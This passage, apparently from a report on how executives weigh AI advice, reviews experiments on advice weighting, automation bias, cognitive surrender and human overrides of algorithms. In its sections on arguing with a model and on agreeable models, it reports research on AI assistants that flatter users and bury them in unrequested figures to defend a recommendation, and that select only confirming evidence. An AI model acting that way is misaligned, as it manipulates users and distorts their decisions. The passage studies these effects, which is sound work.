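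When participants had one adviser, they gave a weight of 0.65 to the city's AI and 0.55 to each of the other advisers, but the margins of error were wide enough that the true order could be different. When they saw both AI systems, they gave 0.37 to the city's AI and 0.28 to the personal assistant, and kept 0.35 for their own forecast. The second AI's weight therefore came mostly from the first. Whether the second AI should have gained any weight depends on how independent the two systems are, since systems trained on similar data may repeat the same opinion.

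These weights depend on how they are calculated. Liu and Sinchaisri's main method fits one weight to all the rounds together, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. When they instead calculated a weight for each round and averaged the results, the weight on the city's AI fell from 0.65 to 0.38. That was the lowest, below 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the human expert. Because the same people's forecasts can support opposite rankings of the advisers, small differences between studies in average weight on advice are not worth taking seriously.

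Some people also never look at the advice. When participants had to type a short code to see the personal assistant's forecast, 20 of the 69 did not obtain it in any of the ten rounds.

### Whether people give the right weight

To judge whether people give an AI's view the right weight, researchers need questions with known answers. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 American adults looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then labelled each person "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", without giving reasons or a probability, and participants could revise their estimates.

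The AI was right 76.3 per cent of the time. Participants' estimates, counted as right if they fell on the correct side of 50 per cent, were right 61.8 per cent of the time before the advice and 66.2 per cent after it. Participants would have gained 14.5 percentage points by copying the AI but gained only 4.4, so on average they gave it too little weight.

The researchers had told half the participants how accurate the AI was, including that it beat most people. Those participants still revised their estimates in much the same way as the others, and afterwards they put the AI's accuracy at 68 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent among those who had been told nothing.

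People's mistakes depended on how sure they had been before hearing the AI's answer. The AI said "over 21" for 83 per cent of people who were over 21 and for 30 per cent of those who were not. If its errors were independent of the participant's, someone who thought there was a 45 per cent chance that the person was over 21 should have moved to about 69 per cent on hearing "over 21". Participants who started around 45 per cent moved up by only about 8 points. Those who had been nearly certain that the person was under 21 moved much further, from an average of 2.5 per cent to 32 per cent, although the same calculation gives 7 per cent. This may still have been sensible, because many of them had been far too certain.

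Undecided executives have the most to gain from a good adviser, yet undecided people in this experiment were slow to change their answers. But participants were judging a stranger's age in a few seconds, which is very different from judging an acquisition, and they didn't have to defend their answers to a board.

Other research suggests that people adjust too little for the quality of the advice. Choi and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Balakrishnan and others found that the weight people give an algorithm depends only weakly on how informative it is compared with their own forecast. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), citing earlier work by the same group, says that people rely too much on the algorithm when their own insight is more valuable and too little when it is less valuable. In the sensor example, a fixed weight of 0.5 on the AI's estimate is too low if the AI's typical error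 is half the executive's, and too high if that error is twice hers.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a similar pattern among pathology experts. They gave advice an average weight of 0.51, and their estimates moved towards it whether following it would have helped or hurt. There are psychological explanations for giving AI too much weight and for giving it too little, but a habit of moving about halfway towards the advice would produce both errors by itself.

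### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. If people weighted advice well, they should do at least as well with AI as the better of the two does alone.

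The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One experiment in the collection used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

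The 2024 findings are partly out of date. They mostly concern older systems that classified or predicted, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35. That loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap.

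AI agents found and read the papers for the new analysis and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included results for the AI working alone, so the evidence of a loss comes from a small and perhaps unusual part of the literature.

The benchmark is also harder to beat than any alternative an executive really has. Researchers can see afterwards whether the person or the AI scored higher in each experiment, but the pump maker has to choose before it knows. Although the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two, it may still have been the best choice available at the time.

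In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. But it fits the arithmetic of independent errors. The pump maker could have the AI estimate how many factories use pumps of the right size, and ask the head of sales how many of those factories' managers would let a supplier monitor the pumps. Each would then supply information the other lacks, and nobody would have to decide how far to move from 100,000 towards 60,000.

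## Why leaders accept AI advice that is wrong

An executive can follow bad advice without relying on AI too much. If a system is right nine times in ten and she cannot tell which recommendation is wrong, it is sensible to follow them all. Her acceptance needs explaining when her own knowledge, or a phone call, would have exposed the error. Psychologists often attribute such cases to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. The term describes the behaviour but does not explain it, and recent experiments, only a few of which recruited managers, point to several different causes.

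### Share-price forecasts with and without colleagues

The best-known experiment on executives appeared in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders showed more than 300 managers and executives a recent price chart for the chipmaker Nvidia, whose shares had risen steeply. Each participant first privately forecast the price one month ahead, according to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025). The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the question with peers or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone revised their forecast.

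People who consulted ChatGPT raised their price forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, and the peer group's proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, while the peer group became less likely to. The researchers took the use of decimals as a sign of overconfidence.

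The accuracy result is weaker than it looks because it depends on one stock in one month. The two groups revised their forecasts in opposite directions, so a single closing price largely determined which group had improved. If Nvidia's price had jumped that month, the ChatGPT users' forecasts would have looked good. The increases in optimism and precision don't depend on the later price. But decimals are an imperfect measure of confidence, since someone who reads "$138.40" in a chatbot's reply may copy the format without feeling any surer.

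The design also changed two things at once, because the people who got ChatGPT did not talk with their colleagues. Çelebi mentions no group that reconsidered alone and none that used both ChatGPT and colleagues. Some of the difference may therefore come from the benefits of talking with peers. The researchers suggest that people in a group moderate extreme views to avoid looking naive.

Another of their explanations is that ChatGPT encouraged executives to assume that the rise would continue. The experiment did not test this, but *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models extend past trends too far when they forecast share returns, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and the ranges they gave were too narrow. Rewording the request reduced the extrapolation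 only modestly, according to *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Green.

The ChatGPT version in the Nvidia experiment had no live market data. Current assistants can search the web, which should help when the problem is stale information, but newer figures alone do not stop a model from extending a trend. The pump maker's chief executive could run the same risk if she pastes in ten years of rising sales and asks what comes next.

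### When a model argues back

An executive who doubts a recommendation will often question the assistant that produced it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees did this with GPT-4. Their task appears to have been the same brand-selection exercise that Randazzo and colleagues used to study cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

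When a consultant questioned GPT-4's recommendation, the model typically gave more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, it also apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

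Suppose the pump maker's chief executive points out that the sensor forecast counts some customers twice. The assistant apologises, calls the error minor and recalculates. It still recommends the investment and adds new figures on market growth and competitors, which she has not checked.

The study documents the model's replies better than their effect. Walsh's account doesn't give the number of consultants who abandoned a correct view, or compare them with people who never challenged the model. A model should also defend an answer that is right, so persistence alone is not a fault. Stephen Downes, a writer on online learning, objects that the researchers used OpenAI's 2023 model and that the case may not have had a correct answer. The model's age is a serious limitation, because developers have since changed how assistants respond to disagreement. His second objection is weaker if this was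 the earlier exercise, which did have a correct answer.

### Models that agree with their user

An assistant can also mislead an executive by siding with her, which researchers call sycophancy. It can do this without making anything up. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as biased selection of the evidence the user sees.

In the paper's experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. If the rule is that the numbers must rise, a user might guess that they must be rising even numbers. The sequences 2, 4, 6 and 10, 12, 14 fit both rules, so she needs to see one like 3, 7, 8 to learn that she is wrong. Random sequences that obeyed the true rule gave people such counterexamples. An ordinary GPT chatbot did not, and it behaved indistinguishably from a chatbot instructed to confirm the user's guess. Users could become strongly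 committed to a belief on very little evidence.

A business case can make an executive too confident even when every fact in it is true. Suppose a chief executive thinks a new sensor has a 60 per cent chance of selling well, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. She asks an AI assistant for evidence and receives five true facts in favour. If she treats each fact as 1.5 times as likely to turn up when the project is good as when it is bad, her odds become 1.5 × 1.5⁵, or about 11.4 to 1, which is a probability of 92 per cent. But if the assistant would have found five favourable facts whether the project was good or bad, her estimate should stay at 60 per cent. Checking the facts would not reveal the error.

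Arguing with an AI assistant is a poor way for an executive to test its advice. Even when the assistant backs down, it may be abandoning a sound recommendation to agree with her.

### Cognitive surrender

People also accept wrong answers without being pressured to. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one task but keeps control of the reasoning.

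The three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o on each of seven puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short rationale.

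Shaw and Nave held the first experiment in a university laboratory with 359 people. Those with access to the chatbot opened it for just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. For the third experiment, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online. They offered some of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

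| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Wrong AI answers followed, once consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

The 80 per cent figure exaggerates the AI's influence, because more than half of people get these puzzles wrong without help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. It includes puzzles for which participants never opened the chat, so reading a wrong answer probably had about twice as large an effect.

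Following the chatbot was a reasonable policy overall. It was right about half the time, and people with access to it averaged about 51 per cent correct, five points more than people without it. On these figures, a chatbot that was right only 36 per cent of the time would have left people no worse off if they had used it in the same way. Confidence rose more than accuracy, from 65 to 77 on a scale of 0 to 100. In the third experiment, people felt about equally sure of their answers whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. More confident answers were still more likely to be correct, but people's confidence gave them little warning of bad advice.

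Reward and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20 to 42 per cent. They also improved people's unaided performance, so wrong advice still lowered performance by about 19 percentage points compared with working alone, against 12 points in the group without rewards. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but there is no sign that motivation made bad advice less harmful. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. If the improvement came mostly from immediate feedback, the finding is of little use for strategic decisions, where such feedback is rare.

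Shaw and Nave had to instruct the chatbot to give wrong answers, and they used puzzles with a single correct answer, which are very different from strategic decisions. They also inferred surrender from people's answers, so someone who read the rationale carefully and found it convincing counted the same as someone who copied the number. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while in the first experiment those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

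### Confidence and the option of waiting

An executive who is unsure about a decision can postpone it and find out more. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, suggests that AI advice may make this less likely. Participants faced six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so the AI's answers were almost always wrong.

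In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 3 per cent. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. The researchers then paid people 10 cents for a right answer, charged them 10 cents for a wrong one, and reminded them of this before every question. People with AI became more cautious but still declined only 8 per cent of questions, while those without it declined 41 per cent. The result was similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries now do in search engines.

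Participants could not have known that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong, so trusting it was more reasonable than their scores make it look. Without AI, people often recognised that they didn't know the answer, but they almost never acted on that ignorance once the AI had given them one. Boards have more at stake than the participants' few cents, and someone usually argues for delay. Still, a chief executive who would have asked for another month of customer interviews may see less need for them once an AI assistant has supplied a sales figure.

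*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed. The effect lasted after people stopped working with the AI, and immediate feedback only partly reduced it. An executive could therefore carry unearned confidence from a decision she made with AI into the next one she makes without it.

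People may also credit AI with ability before they have any evidence of it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, told participants that an AI had predicted which of two options they would choose. On average, participants guessed that such predictions were right 62 per cent of the time, although they had seen no track record and no algorithm was making predictions. When a random device replaced the AI, they guessed 50 per cent. In hypothetical scenarios, a human expert's prediction influenced people's choices somewhat more than an AI's did, so this deference isn't limited to AI.

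### The effect of displayed reasoning

Many AI assistants now show some of the reasoning behind their answers. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether this helps users find mistakes. In the study, 752 online participants played hiring managers and judged 40 candidates. A formula determined who was a good hire from ratings for education, experience and personality fit, with fit weighted most heavily.

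The AI, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw only the candidates' education and experience. Participants saw the same information for the first 20 candidates. For the other 20, they also saw a personality fit rating, which the researchers told them the AI did not have. Participants made a first decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw brief or extensive reasoning.

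When participants had the extra rating, for personality fit, their final decisions matched the AI's 77.3 per cent of the time without displayed reasoning, 81.3 per cent with brief reasoning and 81.7 per cent with extensive reasoning. The rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without displayed reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. The crowding out in the paper's title is therefore partial, because participants kept most of the benefit of what only they knew. Some of the difference between groups may also come from the first 20 candidates, on whom displayed reasoning had slightly improved accuracy, leaving less room for a gain.

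The experiment is still a warning for strategic decisions. A head of sales may know that the company's largest customer will not let a supplier monitor its pumps. That fact may seem minor, even to him, beside the AI's two orderly pages on market growth, although nothing in those pages refutes it.

Explanations may also change who seems responsible for a decision. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could revise their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation, and about half of them also saw which features of the car had influenced the recommendation. The researchers had altered the inputs so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, people abandoned a correct answer for a wrong recommendation in about one of the twelve tasks.

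In the researchers' statistical model, people who found the AI more transparent were directly less likely to give up a correct answer (−0.255). But they also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with following wrong advice (+0.211 and +0.217). The three effects add up to +0.173, so overall, perceived transparency was associated with giving up more correct answers for wrong advice. Perceived transparency did not significantly increase corrections of people's own errors through responsibility or trust.

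This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers randomised whether people saw explanations, but they measured trust and responsibility in a questionnaire afterwards, so people who had followed the AI may have rated it as competent and responsible to justify themselves. The correlation between seeing explanations and giving up correct answers was 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The proposed mechanism resembles Meissner and Keding's risk shift, for which the evidence from managers is also mixed.

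### A lower standard of evidence

A recommendation can change the mistakes people make without changing how many they make. Suppose two managers each review 100 acquisition proposals, of which 50 are good. One approves 30 good proposals and 10 bad ones, and the other approves 40 good ones and 20 bad ones. Both are right 70 times, but the second manager demands less evidence before saying yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate skill from caution, measures that standard as

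c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of good proposals approved, F is the share of bad ones approved, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The first manager's c is about 0.29 and the second's is about −0.29. A lower value means a greater readiness to say yes.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used this measure in an experiment with 290 British participants, who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked without AI, some received recommendations, with or without explanations, from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some had only tools for exploring the evidence. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but compared with no AI, recommendations alone lowered c by 0.19 and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. People who had only the exploration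 tools kept about the same standard as those without AI.

Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, but a lower standard of evidence isn't always worse. Without AI, their participants were very reluctant to report a theme (criterion c of about 1.16), so recommendations moved them closer to a neutral standard. For an acquisition, the direction of the shift matters more, because buying a bad company usually costs far more than missing a good one. Participants who knew more about the task, though still lay people rather than experienced professionals, were better at telling true themes from false ones, but their standard of evidence was no more stable.

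### What may be different about senior people

None of these experiments compared senior managers with junior staff on the same wrong advice, so they cannot show that leaders are more easily misled. Some features of senior jobs could make leaders more likely to accept wrong advice, but the evidence for these effects is uneven.

Time pressure is the one explanation that researchers have tested directly, though not on executives. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy without AI from 47 to 33 per cent. But the limit did not clearly make people who consulted the chatbot more likely to follow its wrong answers, which they did 72 per cent of the time with the limit and 75 per cent without it. It is plausible that a busy chief executive would accept wrong advice for lack of time to phone the head of sales, but 30-second puzzles cannot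 test that.

Leaders may accept wrong AI advice because they need to look certain, but this is conjecture. Boards and investors expect a chief executive to have a view, and an assistant can give her a precise one in seconds. The decimals in the Nvidia forecasts fit this idea, but those forecasts were private at first, and the experiment did not vary how much participants needed to impress an audience. To test the idea, researchers could ask some executives to defend their forecasts before a board and let others submit theirs anonymously.

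Leaders may accept wrong advice because subordinates stay silent, but this too is conjecture. If the chief executive opens a meeting by reading out the AI's recommendation, a finance manager who disagrees has to contradict both the AI and her boss. The Nvidia experiment shows that discussion with peers can restrain optimism. But its participants talked as equals, and discussion may restrain optimism much less when one person controls the others' promotions.

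Summaries could mislead leaders more than other staff, because leaders read so many of them. Suppose the pump maker interviews ten customers and six refuse to share data from their factories. An AI summary reports that "customers see value in predictive maintenance but have some concerns about data". The chief executive cannot tell from that sentence that six of the ten refused. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* reports on two 2026 articles that describe a related problem, in which low-quality AI output accumulates and degrades a company's knowledge. The articles put the cost of the resulting rework at $9 million a year. This is evidence about the quality of internal documents, but it doesn't show how often those documents lead executives to make wrong decisions.

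Seniority may also protect people from accepting wrong advice. Executives often know their industry well, and one who has closed two failed factories might reject a confidently worded forecast that a new analyst would accept. Many executives also enjoy demanding analysis, and in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who enjoyed it tended to resist the chatbot's errors more.

### Why more checking may not catch more errors

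In Charter's survey, executives also reported checking AI output more often than their staff did. Even if they do, they may accept more wrong recommendations, because how often someone checks matters less than how likely each check is to find an error. Suppose an executive and an analyst each receive 100 wrong recommendations. The executive checks 80 and spots the error in a fifth of those, or 16, so she accepts 84. The analyst checks only 70 but spots the error in two-fifths of those, or 28, so he accepts 72.

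Nobody has measured those detection rates for executives' real decisions, but the experiments give reason to expect low ones. An executive may check a recommendation by asking the assistant whether it is sure, but the consultants who questioned GPT-4 often received a stronger argument for the same answer. She may read the displayed reasoning, which made participants in the hiring experiment more inclined to agree. Or she may ask for supporting evidence and receive five true facts that an assistant could have found for almost any project. All three feel like diligence, so she could honestly tell a pollster that she had checked the advice.

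Even a careful check against outside sources covers only what a document contains. The pump maker's chief executive could trace every figure in an AI-written brief to a reliable source and still not notice that a three-year cut-off had removed the other options.

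## Why leaders overrule AI advice that is right

An override is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. Some overrides prevent mistakes, while others reject correct advice, which is called underreliance. If the pump maker's chief executive funds the sensors despite a correct forecast that customers will not pay for them, she may have several reasons, some unrelated to the forecast.

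### Losing faith after a visible error

Algorithm aversion is especially likely after people have seen the algorithm err. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Dietvorst and others which found that people tolerate errors less from algorithms than from humans.

How much one error should lower an executive's trust in an AI system depends on the record she has already seen. Suppose she thinks a system is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90 per cent of the time, or poor, meaning right 60 per cent of the time. If its first recommendation is wrong, the chance that it is good falls to 20 per cent, because a poor system errs four times as often. If the error instead comes after 20 recommendations, 18 of them right, the chance is still about 96 per cent, and abandoning the system would be a mistake.

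Executives seldom have even twenty results by which to judge an AI's strategic advice, so losing faith in it after one bad recommendation can be reasonable. It is unreasonable if they judge people more gently for similar errors. For example, a chief executive might drop the AI after one bad forecast but blame the economy when her head of sales misses by as much.

A simple mistake can also lead an executive to reject AI advice that is right. AI sometimes fails at things people find easy and succeeds at things they find hard. An assistant that gets the name of the company's own factory wrong looks foolish, but its estimate of the market may be better than the executive's.

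### Advice that is hard to defend, and a threat to authority

An executive has to explain a strategic decision to the board, to investors and to the staff who will carry it out. "Three of our largest customers told me they would buy it" is easier to defend than "The model scored it at 71", even if the model has the better record, so she may prefer a weaker argument that she can explain. This cause of underreliance should matter less with conversational assistants, which give reasons for whatever they recommend, though the reasons may be poor.

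Some people also reject advice to protect their position. Yang and colleagues cite work by Lebovitz and others in which professionals saw AI as a threat to their authority to decide. A chief executive known for predicting the market well could lose standing if a system predicts it better. Meissner and Keding associate sceptics with an illusion of control, which would make rejecting the system's advice feel like diligence to her. Researchers have not measured any of this well in executives.

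### Looking dependent on AI

Researchers have better evidence on people's fear of looking dependent on AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as bear, boat and clock. For each image, the workers gave an answer and then saw a recommendation from an AI that they knew was right 85 per cent of the time. If the two answers differed, they could keep their own or switch.

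A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and higher scores improved their chances of a second job at double the pay. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only how accurate their final answers were. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The workers knew what the specialist would see.

Workers whose reliance was private switched on 30.5 per cent of all images, compared with 26.2 per cent of those whose reliance was visible. On images where the AI disagreed with them, the rates were 64 and 56 per cent. Final accuracy was 79.1 per cent in the private group and 76.4 per cent in the visible group. The visible group spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly cancelled 14 per cent of the switches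 in the private group's results, accuracy fell by about as much as the gap between the groups.

The effect appeared even though the workers knew the specialist had been told to consider only how accurate the workers would be at the same task with the same AI. Some workers were told that the specialist had been assured of their good track record, but this made no difference.

Almog let the workers choose a strength to emphasise in their public feedback, to find out what they feared. In the private group, 11.9 per cent chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 25.8 per cent of the workers who expected the feedback to disclose their AI use. This result is less convincing than the main one because the instructions reminded the second group that heavy reliance on AI might worry employers.

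The workers had some reason to worry about being seen to rely on AI. Almog paid returning workers to rate other people's profiles by how well they expected each person to do next time. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a rating by about one point, while each extra percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. In Almog's model, a worker judged only on accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever her confidence is below the AI's accuracy, here 85 per cent. If she expects a penalty of 0.36, the threshold drops to 0.85 − 0.36, or 49 per cent. She would then keep an answer she is 60 per cent sure of, although the AI is much more likely to be right.

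Labelling images for $10 is very different from running a company, but other people watch executives' decisions too. The surveys of hidden use suggest that many executives avoid the problem by consulting AI privately. If that privacy is why they feel free to follow AI advice, a company that starts recording every use of AI could lead them to reject more good advice. Nobody seems to have tested this on executives.

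### Hiring managers who overruled a test

Field evidence on the harm from overrides comes mostly from older and simpler systems. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced a computer-scored test for low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but the 445 managers could hire whomever they liked. The companies cared most about how long people stayed, since half of those who left did so within 99 days, after weeks of paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%.

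A manager made an exception by hiring a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Suppose ten higher-rated "green" applicants and ten lower-rated "yellow" applicants compete for five jobs. A manager who hires four greens and one yellow has chosen that yellow over six greens, making six exceptions out of a possible 50, or 12 per cent. The actual average was 22 per cent.

Managers make exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations because they have information the test lacks, or because they are biased or mistaken. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people hired stayed in the job for 6 to 7 per cent less time. This suggests that better information was not the main reason for the exceptions, since it should have led to better hires.

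Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellows hired after greens had turned the job down. But the result held where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs. The researchers also compared applicants whom a manager had passed over and hired in a later month with those hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12 per cent longer than such reds. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4 per cent longer, which could be chance. The researchers found no sign that workers hired as exceptions made up for leaving early by working faster.

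The study compared managers who chose to make more or fewer exceptions, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. It also shows only that overrides were harmful on balance, and some managers may have had good reasons for theirs.

### Merchants who overruled stocking software

FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a car-parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million parts, of which an average shop can stock about 25,000. Software recommends which parts each shop should stock, and a handful of managers can override it.

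In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha measured the effect of merchants' overrides at a car-parts retailer. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent on average. They lowered profits on mature and declining products but raised them on products whose sales were still growing.

In a later experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the sales forecast that went into the inventory software, rather than the software's decision. Overall, profitability was 4.92 per cent higher than with full automation. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, so this result doesn't establish that people should correct the inputs and leave the outputs alone.

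They agree that merchants' changes help with growing products, for which past sales are a poor guide. In the later experiment, which covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, the average squared forecast error for growing products was 2.35 with the merchants' changes and 5.98 without them, on the study's scale. For established products it was about 2.25 either way. Nearly all the net gain in profit came from the highest-earning fifth of products. Yet the merchants were not very selective. Among established products, Kesavan and colleagues found that merchants overrode the advice on 82 per cent of the high earners and 79 per cent of the low earners, although the overrides on low earners brought no clear benefit.

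### A banker with the final say

In an experiment at a large German savings bank, Yang and colleagues tested whether giving a person the final say makes an AI's advice worse, and how customers respond to that person's involvement. In 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten personal loans as possible investments, first alone and then after seeing an AI's risk rating. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30 per cent of cases.

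These recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The researchers conclude that the bankers did not compromise quality. But with so few bankers, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 2, so a modest loss of accuracy remains possible.

The researchers then gave advice on ten of the loans to customers visiting two branches, and analysed 130 customers' decisions. Each customer decided whether to invest 100 euros in each loan, saw the advice and decided again, knowing that a lottery would turn some of these decisions into real payments. The researchers told one group that the advice came from an AI, and a second group that it came from a banker working with an AI. They gave a third group the same advice as the second but mentioned only the banker.

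Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker with an AI than when it came from the AI alone. The two groups received partly different advice, but the gap was similar on the four loans where the advice was identical (79 per cent with the banker, 68 per cent without). The gap was clearest for the riskier loans. Hiding the AI's role made no significant difference, so customers did not seem to be following the banker more because they thought two advisers were better than one. In a follow-up online experiment with identical advice and the same stated accuracy, people again followed the banker with AI more. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust rather than to a belief that the banker improved the advice.

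Following the advice raised customers' final payoffs, because seven of the ten recommendations were right. Yang and colleagues put the gain at 45 per cent, but this does not mean that the average customer took home 45 per cent more. They calculated it from the logarithm of the payoffs, which gives extra weight to very poor results. They also warn that the same trust would harm customers if the advice were bad.

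The researchers also gave customers the recommendation that bankers had made most often for each loan, which removed eccentric overrides by individual bankers.

The experiment suggests that a leader's final say can help a company even when it does not improve the decision. The pump maker's engineers might resist a plan from a machine yet commit to it if the chief executive adopted it as her own. But her approval would win them over even if she had not examined the plan.

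### What makes an override justified

An override is most likely to help when the executive has something the system lacked, such as private information. If the largest customer has told the head of sales that it will not allow remote monitoring, and nobody entered this into the system, she can explain why the forecast is wrong. Fildes and Goodwin, who study demand planning, note that planners adjust forecasts to reflect information from sales and marketing, but also because the previous forecast missed badly or because they are optimistic.

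The situation may have changed since the system's data ended. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov write that interruptions and competitors' actions can change demand suddenly. If a rival announced a cheaper sensor yesterday, last month's forecast needs correcting.

Leaders may also overrule a system because it is working towards the wrong goal. For example, it might recommend closing a factory to save money when the board has promised to keep it open. Leaders can easily abuse this reason. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* explains that supermarket managers may depart from a system's order advice when their own incentives differ from its aim of minimising costs. An override is justified when it serves one of the company's goals rather than a personal one, such as a chief executive's wish to run a larger company.

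Discomfort alone is a much weaker reason to overrule the AI. Sometimes it reflects experience that an executive cannot yet put into words, so it is a good reason to investigate. But executives also feel it when they dislike the conclusion, when their pride is hurt, or when they fear looking dependent. Habitual overrides are especially suspect. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers constantly postponed orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders that it did not. They are unlikely to have had new information every time.

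Even a real reason does not justify a change of any size. Kesavan and colleagues show that, leaving aside any consistent bias, a manager's changes make forecasts more accurate only if

ρ < −½ × (σ_η / σ_ε)

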